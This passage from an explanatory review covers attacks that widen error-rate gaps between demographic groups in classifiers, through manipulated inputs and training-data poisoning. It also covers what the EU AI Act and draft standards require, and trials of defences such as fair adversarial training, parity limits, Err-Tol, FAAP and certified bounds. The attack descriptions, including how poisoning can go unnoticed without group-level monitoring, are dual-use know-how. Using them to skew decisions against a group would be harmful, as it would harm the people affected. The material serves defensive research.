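One person's effect would also be too small to distinguish from sampling error. If an audit covers 500 qualified applicants and finds a true positive rate of 0.80, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. Reversing one decision changes the rate by 0.2 points.

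People who alter their records for their own benefit often narrow the gap between groups. A qualified applicant who avoids a wrongful rejection this way raises their group's TPR, which helps close the gap if that group had the lower rate. But many people acting separately can widen the gap when one group can alter its records more easily, as in the earlier examples of applicants responding to a published threshold.

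When the number of positive decisions is fixed, changing one person's input can directly change the decision about someone else. Suppose an employer interviews the ten highest-scoring candidates, and an unqualified man alters his CV to reach tenth place. He displaces a qualified woman, although her CV hasn't changed. If there are 20 qualified women, their true positive rate falls by 5 percentage points. Each altered CV displaces only one candidate, so a large employer's error rates would barely change unless many candidates altered theirs.

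An altered record can have a longer-lasting effect if the developer later trains on it. The change is then a form of poisoning and can influence decisions about people who had nothing to do with it.

### Documented incidents

Neither Ghosh and colleagues nor Cerreta and Costa cite a case in which someone deliberately widened the gap in error rates between groups in a working system. Because these are only two research papers, this is weak evidence that no such attack has occurred. In 2022, Ghosh and colleagues knew of few services besides Shopify and LinkedIn that used fair ranking, and saw an opportunity to develop protections before such systems became common.

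An investigator also couldn't identify an attack on a working detector just from a gap in error rates between groups, because similar gaps can arise without one. Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *FYC*, cite a deepfake detector that wrongly flagged genuine images of women 14.0% of the time and those of men 7.7% of the time, with no attacker involved. To identify an attack, the investigator would need to compare the errors on the original and altered inputs, and would need evidence of who made the changes and why.

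Many operators may never notice the gap. Chan and Tong point out that a poisoning attack on fairness can go undetected if nobody monitors results for the affected group. Monitoring requires data on group membership. Ghosh and colleagues write that large image collections often lack this data and that adding it by hand is too expensive.

### What EU law requires

Most of the EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, essential services, law enforcement and justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review confirms that the earlier date covers credit assessment.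 White & Case does not list content moderation among the areas covered, so these rules would probably not apply to an ordinary filter for online posts.

*Article 15*, published by the European Commission, is the EU AI Act's main provision on attacks. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their "use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, technical measures must address data poisoning and adversarial examples. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs.

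Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret "robustness" in Article 15 as protection against accidental problems and "cybersecurity" as protection against deliberate ones. Fairness attacks would therefore come under cybersecurity, where the wording is less strict, since systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues accept that no provider can prevent every attack.

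The wording of Article 15 fits some fairness attacks better than others. It describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, but an attacker can also widen the gap between groups by correcting one group's errors. This still alters the system's outputs, so the general duty to resist tampering should cover it. It is less clear whether a broker with permission to submit applications counts as an "unauthorised" third party.

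Nolte and colleagues read an annex to the Act as requiring providers to measure accuracy for specific groups as well as overall. But the provider chooses the metric, and could miss a violation of equalized odds by choosing plain accuracy. Article 13 requires a system's instructions to include its performance on specific groups only "when appropriate" (Springlex, *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*).

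The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take steps against any they find, but it doesn't mention attacks.

None of these three articles explicitly requires a provider to test fairness under attack, but a regulator might derive that duty by combining them. If accuracy includes accuracy for each group, and a system's performance must withstand attack, then each group's accuracy should too. Researchers usually measure robustness by comparing accuracy on ordinary and altered data, and a provider could compare each group's FNR and FPR the same way. The articles don't specify which attacks to test or how large a gap is acceptable.

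Technical standards are meant to supply such details, and a provider that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft cybersecurity standard from May 2026, has sections on testing for poisoning and adversarial inputs, including assumptions about what the attacker knows. Its table of contents has no heading on fairness between groups, and its introduction leaves data governance and the protection of fundamental rights to other rules. Another CEN/CENELEC draft, *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, covers bias from data and design choices, but its summary doesn't mention attacks. Unless the detailed clauses connect the two subjects, a provider could follow both standards by testing accuracy under attack and fairness on ordinary data, without testing fairness under attack.

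## Trials of defences

Chai and Wang tested their defence against a test-time attack on fairness, Rivas and Frank tested theirs against an attack on accuracy, and Zeng and colleagues tested theirs against poisoned training photographs. A defence's success against one of these threats is only weak evidence that it would work against another.

### Fair adversarial training

Chai and Wang combine adversarial training with a fairness constraint. An accuracy attack alters the training inputs, and the network learns to classify the altered versions correctly while keeping the gap between groups small:

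minimise (1/N) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ′), yᵢ ), subject to L ≤ γ

Here xᵢ′ is person i's record after the accuracy attack, ℓ is the loss on one record, L is the relaxed fairness gap and γ is the largest gap the developer will accept.

The two parts address different terms of the inequality described earlier, in which the parity gap under attack is at most the gap before the attack plus the average score change in each group. The following invented figures show how they could add up.

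| Training | Gap in average scores before the attack | Average change in A | Average change in B | Upper limit under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Fairness constraint alone | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Adversarial training alone | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Real training is less tidy, because a constraint that shrinks the gap can also make scores easier to move.

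Chai and Wang train the network on accuracy attacks because their theorems link resistance to these attacks with resistance to fairness attacks. But where the two attacks push scores in opposite directions, the network never trains on the inputs a fairness attacker would send. It resists those inputs only if training has made the score less sensitive in both directions.

The trials compared eight networks on each of the four datasets, all under the parity attack. One network had ordinary training, and three had only a fairness correction, which gave no protection, as described earlier. The other four had adversarial training, alone or with one of the same corrections.

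As the attack got stronger, adversarial training alone slowed the growth of both the parity gap and the equalized-odds gap, and each group's TPR and FPR changed more gradually. The combined method had even smaller gaps and higher accuracy under attack. Results for its three versions partly overlapped, so the choice of correction may matter less than adding adversarial training to it.

A larger perturbation budget during training gave more protection, with or without a fairness correction. This is compatible with Ma and colleagues' finding that a larger training budget widened differences in accuracy under attack, because they compared output classes, not protected groups.

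Chai and Wang used the parity attack to alter inputs from the Adult dataset, then trained a network on them. This network resisted accuracy attacks much better than an ordinary one.

This is the most direct evidence that a defence can work against test-time fairness attacks, but it comes from a single study of one type of network. All the attacks also targeted demographic parity, so the experiments didn't test cases where an equalized-odds attack would push people in different directions.

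### Adversarial training with a parity limit

Rivas and Frank also combine adversarial training with a fairness constraint, but they set an explicit limit on the parity gap, which they call a budget. Let q be the difference between men's and women's average scores on the attacked training records. The limit is

q² ≤ τ

With τ = 0.015, the average scores may differ by up to √0.015, or about 12 percentage points. After each pass through the data, the method measures the gap and adjusts the penalty according to how far the gap is above or below the limit. The trials used five values of τ from 0.005 to 0.025, which allow gaps of about 7 to 16 points. All 30 models met their limit on validation data at some point in training.

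The accuracy attack widened the parity gap, and adversarial training without a limit removed 85.7% of that increase for logistic regression and 89.5% for the neural network. It also reduced the share of correct decisions that the strongest attack reversed, from 14.3% to 2.4% for logistic regression and from 18.6% to 3.3% for the neural network. The parity gap on unaltered records barely changed.

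The table shows average results under the strongest attack. A positive gap means that men have the higher rate. The FPR gaps are approximate and are calculated from the other figures, the base rates (31% for men and 11% for women) and the share of records in Adult that are men's (about two-thirds).

| | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary training | 64.1% | 23.9 | +14.0 | +20 |
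| – adversarial training | 71.9% | 19.2 | +16.1 | +10 |
| – with τ = 0.025 | 70.7% | 15.4 | +9.8 | +7 |
| – with τ = 0.015 | 67.3% | 9.2 | −2.7 | +3 |
| – with τ = 0.005 | 59.0% | 0.3 | −19.9 | −1 |
| Neural network, ordinary training | 62.8% | 24.2 | +6.4 | +23 |
| – adversarial training | 74.2% | 18.9 | +9.9 | +10 |
| – with τ = 0.025 | 73.1% | 14.8 | +1.8 | +7 |
| – with τ = 0.015 | 71.1% | 9.6 | −9.8 | +3 |
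| – with τ = 0.005 | 67.0% | 2.9 | −22.5 | −1 |

Adversarial training roughly halved the FPR gap under attack but didn't reduce the TPR gap, so it helped with equalized odds but not equal opportunity. On unaltered records, the sum of logistic regression's TPR and FPR gaps rose from about 20 points to 25, although the TPR gap varied a lot between runs. Rivas and Frank cite an earlier study by Sooksatra and Rivas (2021), which also found that adversarial training can worsen equalized odds on Adult.

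A limit of τ = 0.015 cut the parity gap under attack by 52.2% in logistic regression and 49.2% in the neural network, compared with adversarial training alone. It also lowered balanced accuracy by 4.6 and 3.1 points, respectively, but both models remained more accurate under attack than ordinarily trained models. On unaltered records, however, balanced accuracy was lower than with ordinary training, by 7.3 points for logistic regression and about 4 points for the neural network.

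Most of the reduction in the parity gap came from labelling fewer men as high earners. On unaltered records, the limit lowered the share of men whom logistic regression labelled this way by 8.4 points and raised the share of women by only 1.0 point. Men's TPR fell by almost 16 points, so about one in six high-earning men were no longer labelled correctly. Women's TPR rose by 4.5 points.

### Why a tighter parity limit reverses the TPR gap

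The reversal follows from the difference in base rates, through the parity identity used in earlier sections. To derive the identity, write M for men, W for women and π for a group's base rate, and start from each group's acceptance rate, π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR. Subtract women's rate from men's, then subtract and add back the rate that women would have if their base rate were the same as men's. Collecting terms gives

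parity gap = π(M) · [TPR(M) − TPR(W)] + (1 − π(M)) · [FPR(M) − FPR(W)] + [π(M) − π(W)] · [TPR(W) − FPR(W)]

In Adult, men's base rate is about 20 points higher than women's, and any useful classifier has a higher TPR than FPR among women, which makes the last term positive. For the parity gap to be zero, the first two terms must sum to a negative number, so women must have a higher TPR than men, a higher FPR or both.

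In the logistic regression with the tightest limit, the FPRs were almost equal, so nearly all of the adjustment was in the TPRs. Women's TPR exceeded their FPR by about 0.35, which makes the last term about 7 points. Cancelling it through TPRs alone would require a TPR gap of about 22 points (7/0.31) in women's favour. The measured gap was 19.87 points, and the small remaining parity and FPR gaps explain the difference.

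The leading group changes only when the two TPRs shift relative to each other by more than the original gap, because the new gap is the old one plus the change in men's TPR minus the change in women's. For logistic regression on unaltered records, men's TPR was originally 17.3 points higher than women's, but it fell by 15.7 points while women's rose by 4.5. This relative shift of 20.3 points put women about 3 points ahead.

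Rivas and Frank report that their measured rates satisfy this condition, as they must, because it restates the definition of the gap. The experiment's main finding is that an ordinary parity limit easily produces such a large shift. Under the strongest attack, tightening τ from 0.025 to 0.005 moved the TPR gap from +9.76 to −19.87 points in logistic regression and from +1.75 to −22.50 points in the neural network.

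Rivas and Frank followed 24 combinations of model, run and attack strength, and the TPR gap reversed sign in 18 of them, at different values of τ. At τ = 0.015, the average gap for logistic regression was −2.7 points with a standard deviation of 5.1, so it would be wrong to say that this setting achieves equal opportunity.

The tightest parity limit can be a bad choice for equalized odds. For logistic regression, the sizes of the average TPR and FPR gaps add up to about 17 points at the loosest limit, 6 at τ = 0.015 and 21 at the tightest. For the neural network, the sums are 8, 13 and 23 points, so the loosest of these three limits is best.

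These results come from three runs on one dataset, with sex as the only protected characteristic. The attacker tried to lower accuracy, so the trial doesn't show how well the defended models would resist someone trying to widen the gap between men's and women's error rates. Rivas and Frank note that they didn't test a parity limit without adversarial training, or adversarial training with a fixed fairness penalty, so it isn't clear how much of the result depends on combining the two methods or on adjusting the penalty during training.

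### Training on fairness attacks

Zeng and colleagues propose "robust-fair training", which trains a network on inputs generated by fairness attacks. At each step, projected gradient descent (PGD) alters the training photographs to maximise a relaxed fairness gap. The network then learns from the altered photographs with a loss that averages errors within each group before averaging across groups, so that large groups don't dominate the loss. The developer must know each person's group, but not which photographs an attacker has poisoned.

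They tested the defence against their own poisoning attack, using twice as many poisoned photographs as in their main experiments. The table gives results for ResNet-18, with the equalized-odds gap between men and women measured as before.

| Task and version of the attack | Gap before attack | Gap after attack | Gap with defence | Balanced accuracy after attack | Balanced accuracy with defence |
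|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness, whole-group | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Attractiveness, individual | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 68.0% | 72.5% |
| Smiling, whole-group | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 88.9% | 91.5% |
| Smiling, individual | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 90.9% | 91.3% |
| Age (CelebA), whole-group | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| Age (CelebA), individual | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 69.9% | 79.0% |
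| Age (FairFace), whole-group | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 72.2% | 76.6% |
| Age (FairFace), individual | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 71.7% | 75.6% |

Across three networks, the defence reduced the gap in all 24 combinations of network, task and attack. It removed 46% to 67% of the gap in 20 of them and 5% to 22% in the other four. For example, the individual attack raised LightCNN's gap on attractiveness from 0.04 to 0.54, and the defence brought it down to 0.25. Balanced accuracy improved in 22 combinations and fell by 3 and 6 points in the other two, both of which were LightCNN on FairFace.

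Zeng and colleagues do not report testing the group-averaged loss without the altered photographs, so either could have caused the improvement. The results may also be noisy, since for ResNet-18 on attractiveness, the whole-group attack produced a smaller gap with twice as much poison (0.88) than with the original amount (1.05).

Robust-fair training is closer to a defence against test-time fairness attacks than Chai and Wang's method is, because it trains the network on inputs that a fairness attacker might send. But Zeng and colleagues measured fairness only on unaltered test photographs, so they didn't test whether the training protects against such attacks.

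### Learning from false group labels

A developer may have accurate features and labels but inaccurate records of people's groups, because some applicants misreported their group or software filled in missing entries. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, study an attacker who sees all the training data, chooses any share η of the records and changes the group recorded in them. Their method, Err-Tol, has a mathematical guarantee.

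They measure fairness as a ratio, the lowest group's rate divided by the highest group's, and the developer chooses a target ratio τ. For equal opportunity, the rate is the TPR. With enough training data, the guarantee has two parts:

- The classifier's error rate is at most about 2η above that of the most accurate classifier that meets the target.
- Its fairness ratio on the true population is at most about 8ητ / (λ − 2η) below the target.

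For equal opportunity, λ is a lower bound on the share of the whole population that belongs to a given group and that the best fair classifier correctly accepts. The bound has to hold for every group, so the smallest group usually determines λ.

Err-Tol looks for the classifier that is most accurate on the corrupted data while meeting a slightly relaxed fairness target. It also rules out classifiers that make too few of the relevant decisions in any group. A few false labels can greatly change a rate based on 20 people but not one based on 2,000, so this condition keeps the measured ratio close to the true one.

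Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population, half of its members are qualified, and the classifier accepts 80% of those. Then λ is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 8%. If the target ratio is 0.9 and 0.1% of the records have false group labels, the ratio falls by at most 0.09, to 0.81. If 1% of the records have false labels, the bound on the fall is 1.2, which guarantees nothing because the ratio can't be less than zero.

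The formula gives a useful guarantee only when λ is more than ten times η. This helps explain why Err-Tol was no fairer than an unconstrained model in the earlier experiment, where an attacker changed the group field in 3.2% of records. At that level, the guarantee would limit the damage only if the people the best fair classifier correctly accepts from each group made up more than 32% of the whole population.

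Celis and colleagues prove that much better guarantees are impossible, at least when the fairness criterion compares acceptance rates and the developer can choose from a reasonably rich set of classifiers. No method can guarantee an error rate less than η above the best fair classifier's. Without a known lower bound such as λ, no method can guarantee both good accuracy and good fairness.

Another test of Err-Tol used COMPAS, with sex as the protected characteristic and 3.5% of the group labels changed. An unconstrained classifier had an accuracy of 67%, and the ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates was 0.80. Err-Tol raised the ratio to 0.92 against one attacker and 0.91 against another, but its accuracy was only 60% and 61%, respectively. The general formula gives no guarantee at this level of corruption because women make up only about a fifth of the dataset. Err-Tol therefore did much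 better in these trials than its worst-case guarantee.

The difference between Err-Tol and methods designed for random errors was larger on an artificial dataset of 1,000 people. When the attacker changed 5% of the group labels, the accuracy of one such method fell from 100% to 80%, while Err-Tol stayed above 99%. All of these guarantees and trials concern the training data, and they don't limit what an attacker can do by altering inputs after training.

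### Perturbations that make decisions fairer

FAAP, a method by Wang and colleagues, perturbs photographs to hide gender from a classifier that has already been trained. One network is trained to predict a person's gender from the classifier's internal features. A second network, the generator, is trained to alter the photograph so that the first network does no better than chance while the classifier's answer stays correct. No pixel value may change by more than 0.05, which would be about 13/255 if pixels run from 0 to 1.

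The table gives the equalized-odds gap between men and women for several ordinarily trained classifiers. LFW, like CelebA, is a collection of face photographs.

| Task | Gap before | Gap with FAAP | Accuracy before | Accuracy with FAAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness, CelebA | 0.57 | 0.06 | 82.4% | 79.7% |
| Blond hair, CelebA | 0.53 | 0.10 | 95.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, CelebA | 0.08 | 0.03 | 92.6% | 92.5% |
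| Youth, LFW | 0.55 | 0.29 | 83.8% | 81.3% |

FAAP also worked on classifiers that the researchers had deliberately made unfair. Flipping some of the training labels gave one attractiveness classifier a gap of 0.78, which FAAP reduced to 0.12. A hospital or employer that can't retrain a biased model might therefore be able to reduce the harm by processing the model's inputs.

Wang and colleagues tested their perturbations on commercial face-analysis services run by Alibaba and Baidu. They trained the perturbations on two of their own models, then uploaded about 20,000 altered photographs to the services. The gap in detecting smiles fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on both services. Accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points on Alibaba's service and by 2.9 on Baidu's.

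These results also suggest that an attacker might need less information than the formulas for PGD imply. Once trained, the network that alters the photographs needs only the photograph, not the person's recorded gender or true label, because it has learned to respond to whatever in the image reveals them. Wang and colleagues didn't try it, but an attacker could try to train a similar network to widen the gap and then apply it to every incoming photograph.

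Someone who controls the step that applies FAAP could also simply turn it off, and the original gap would return.

Jung and colleagues' method, ALFA, retrains a network's last layer on cases altered by a fairness attack. The altered cases keep their true labels. If the attack raises the scores of unqualified applicants in group A, the layer is trained on high-scoring cases labelled "unqualified" and learns to reject them. If it also lowers the scores of qualified applicants in group B, the layer learns to accept cases that it used to reject.

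The attack could change the data so much that the cases no longer resemble real people. To prevent this, Jung and colleagues add a penalty on the distance between the original and altered data. Increasing the penalty generally preserved accuracy better but made the results less fair.

ALFA was tested on four tables of personal data, on CelebA and on Wikipedia comments, with several kinds of model. In the reported results, it ranked first or second among the methods compared, including FAAP, in the trade-off between accuracy and the equalized-odds gap. The proof that retraining always narrows the gap is less convincing. It relies on the claim that extra weight on the region where one group suffers more errors will move the boundary in the right direction, but it doesn't rule out that the boundary moves too far or creates new errors elsewhere.

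The ALFA experiments measured fairness on ordinary data, so they don't show whether ALFA makes a classifier harder to attack. It might, because it is a form of adversarial training against a fairness attack, but retraining only the last layer leaves the earlier layers as easy to manipulate as before.

### What it takes to guarantee a limit on the gap

When a defence withstands PGD, this shows only that one attack failed. A certified bound, by contrast, guarantees mathematically that no change within the perturbation budget can produce a fairness gap above a stated size. Rivas and Frank say that their results are not certificates.

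For a linear classifier, the calculation is short. In the earlier example, the lender accepts applicants with z of at least 0, and the budget lets an attacker move z by at most 0.3. For each group,

lowest possible TPR = share of qualified applicants with z ≥ 0.3

highest possible TPR = share of qualified applicants with z ≥ −0.3

In that example, group A's TPR can be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90 and group B's from 0.50 to 0.84. The largest possible gap is therefore 0.90 − 0.50, or 40 percentage points, whatever method the attacker uses. The same calculation for unqualified applicants bounds the FPR gap, and adding the two bounds gives one for equalized odds. The calculation takes one pass through the data, even for a linear model with thousands of features.

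PGD is also exact for a linear model if its steps can use the whole budget. The steps could do so in Rivas and Frank's tests, so for logistic regression the attack found the worst possible loss of accuracy for each record within the tests' rules.

For a deep network, an auditor can use randomized smoothing, described earlier, to find a distance for each person within which the averaged network's decision will very probably stay the same. The auditor treats a decision as fixed if this distance is at least the budget. To calculate the lowest possible TPR, the auditor has to assume that an attacker could reverse all remaining approvals, and to calculate the highest, all remaining rejections.

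This assumption can make the bound very loose. Suppose smoothing guarantees only 5 of the 20 rejections among group A's qualified applicants, and only 15 of the 40 approvals among group B's. The bound must then allow for a TPR as high as 0.95 in A and as low as 15/50, or 0.30, in B. The certified limit on the gap is 65 points, even if no real attack could produce a gap above 40.

Smoothing certificates also usually cover changes up to a given Euclidean (straight-line) size, so an auditor has to convert a budget that applies to each pixel separately. Changing each of 10,000 pixel values by 0.01, for example, produces a change of Euclidean size 1.0. Either kind of certificate applies only to the people in the audit, so an estimate for future applicants also has to allow for sampling error.
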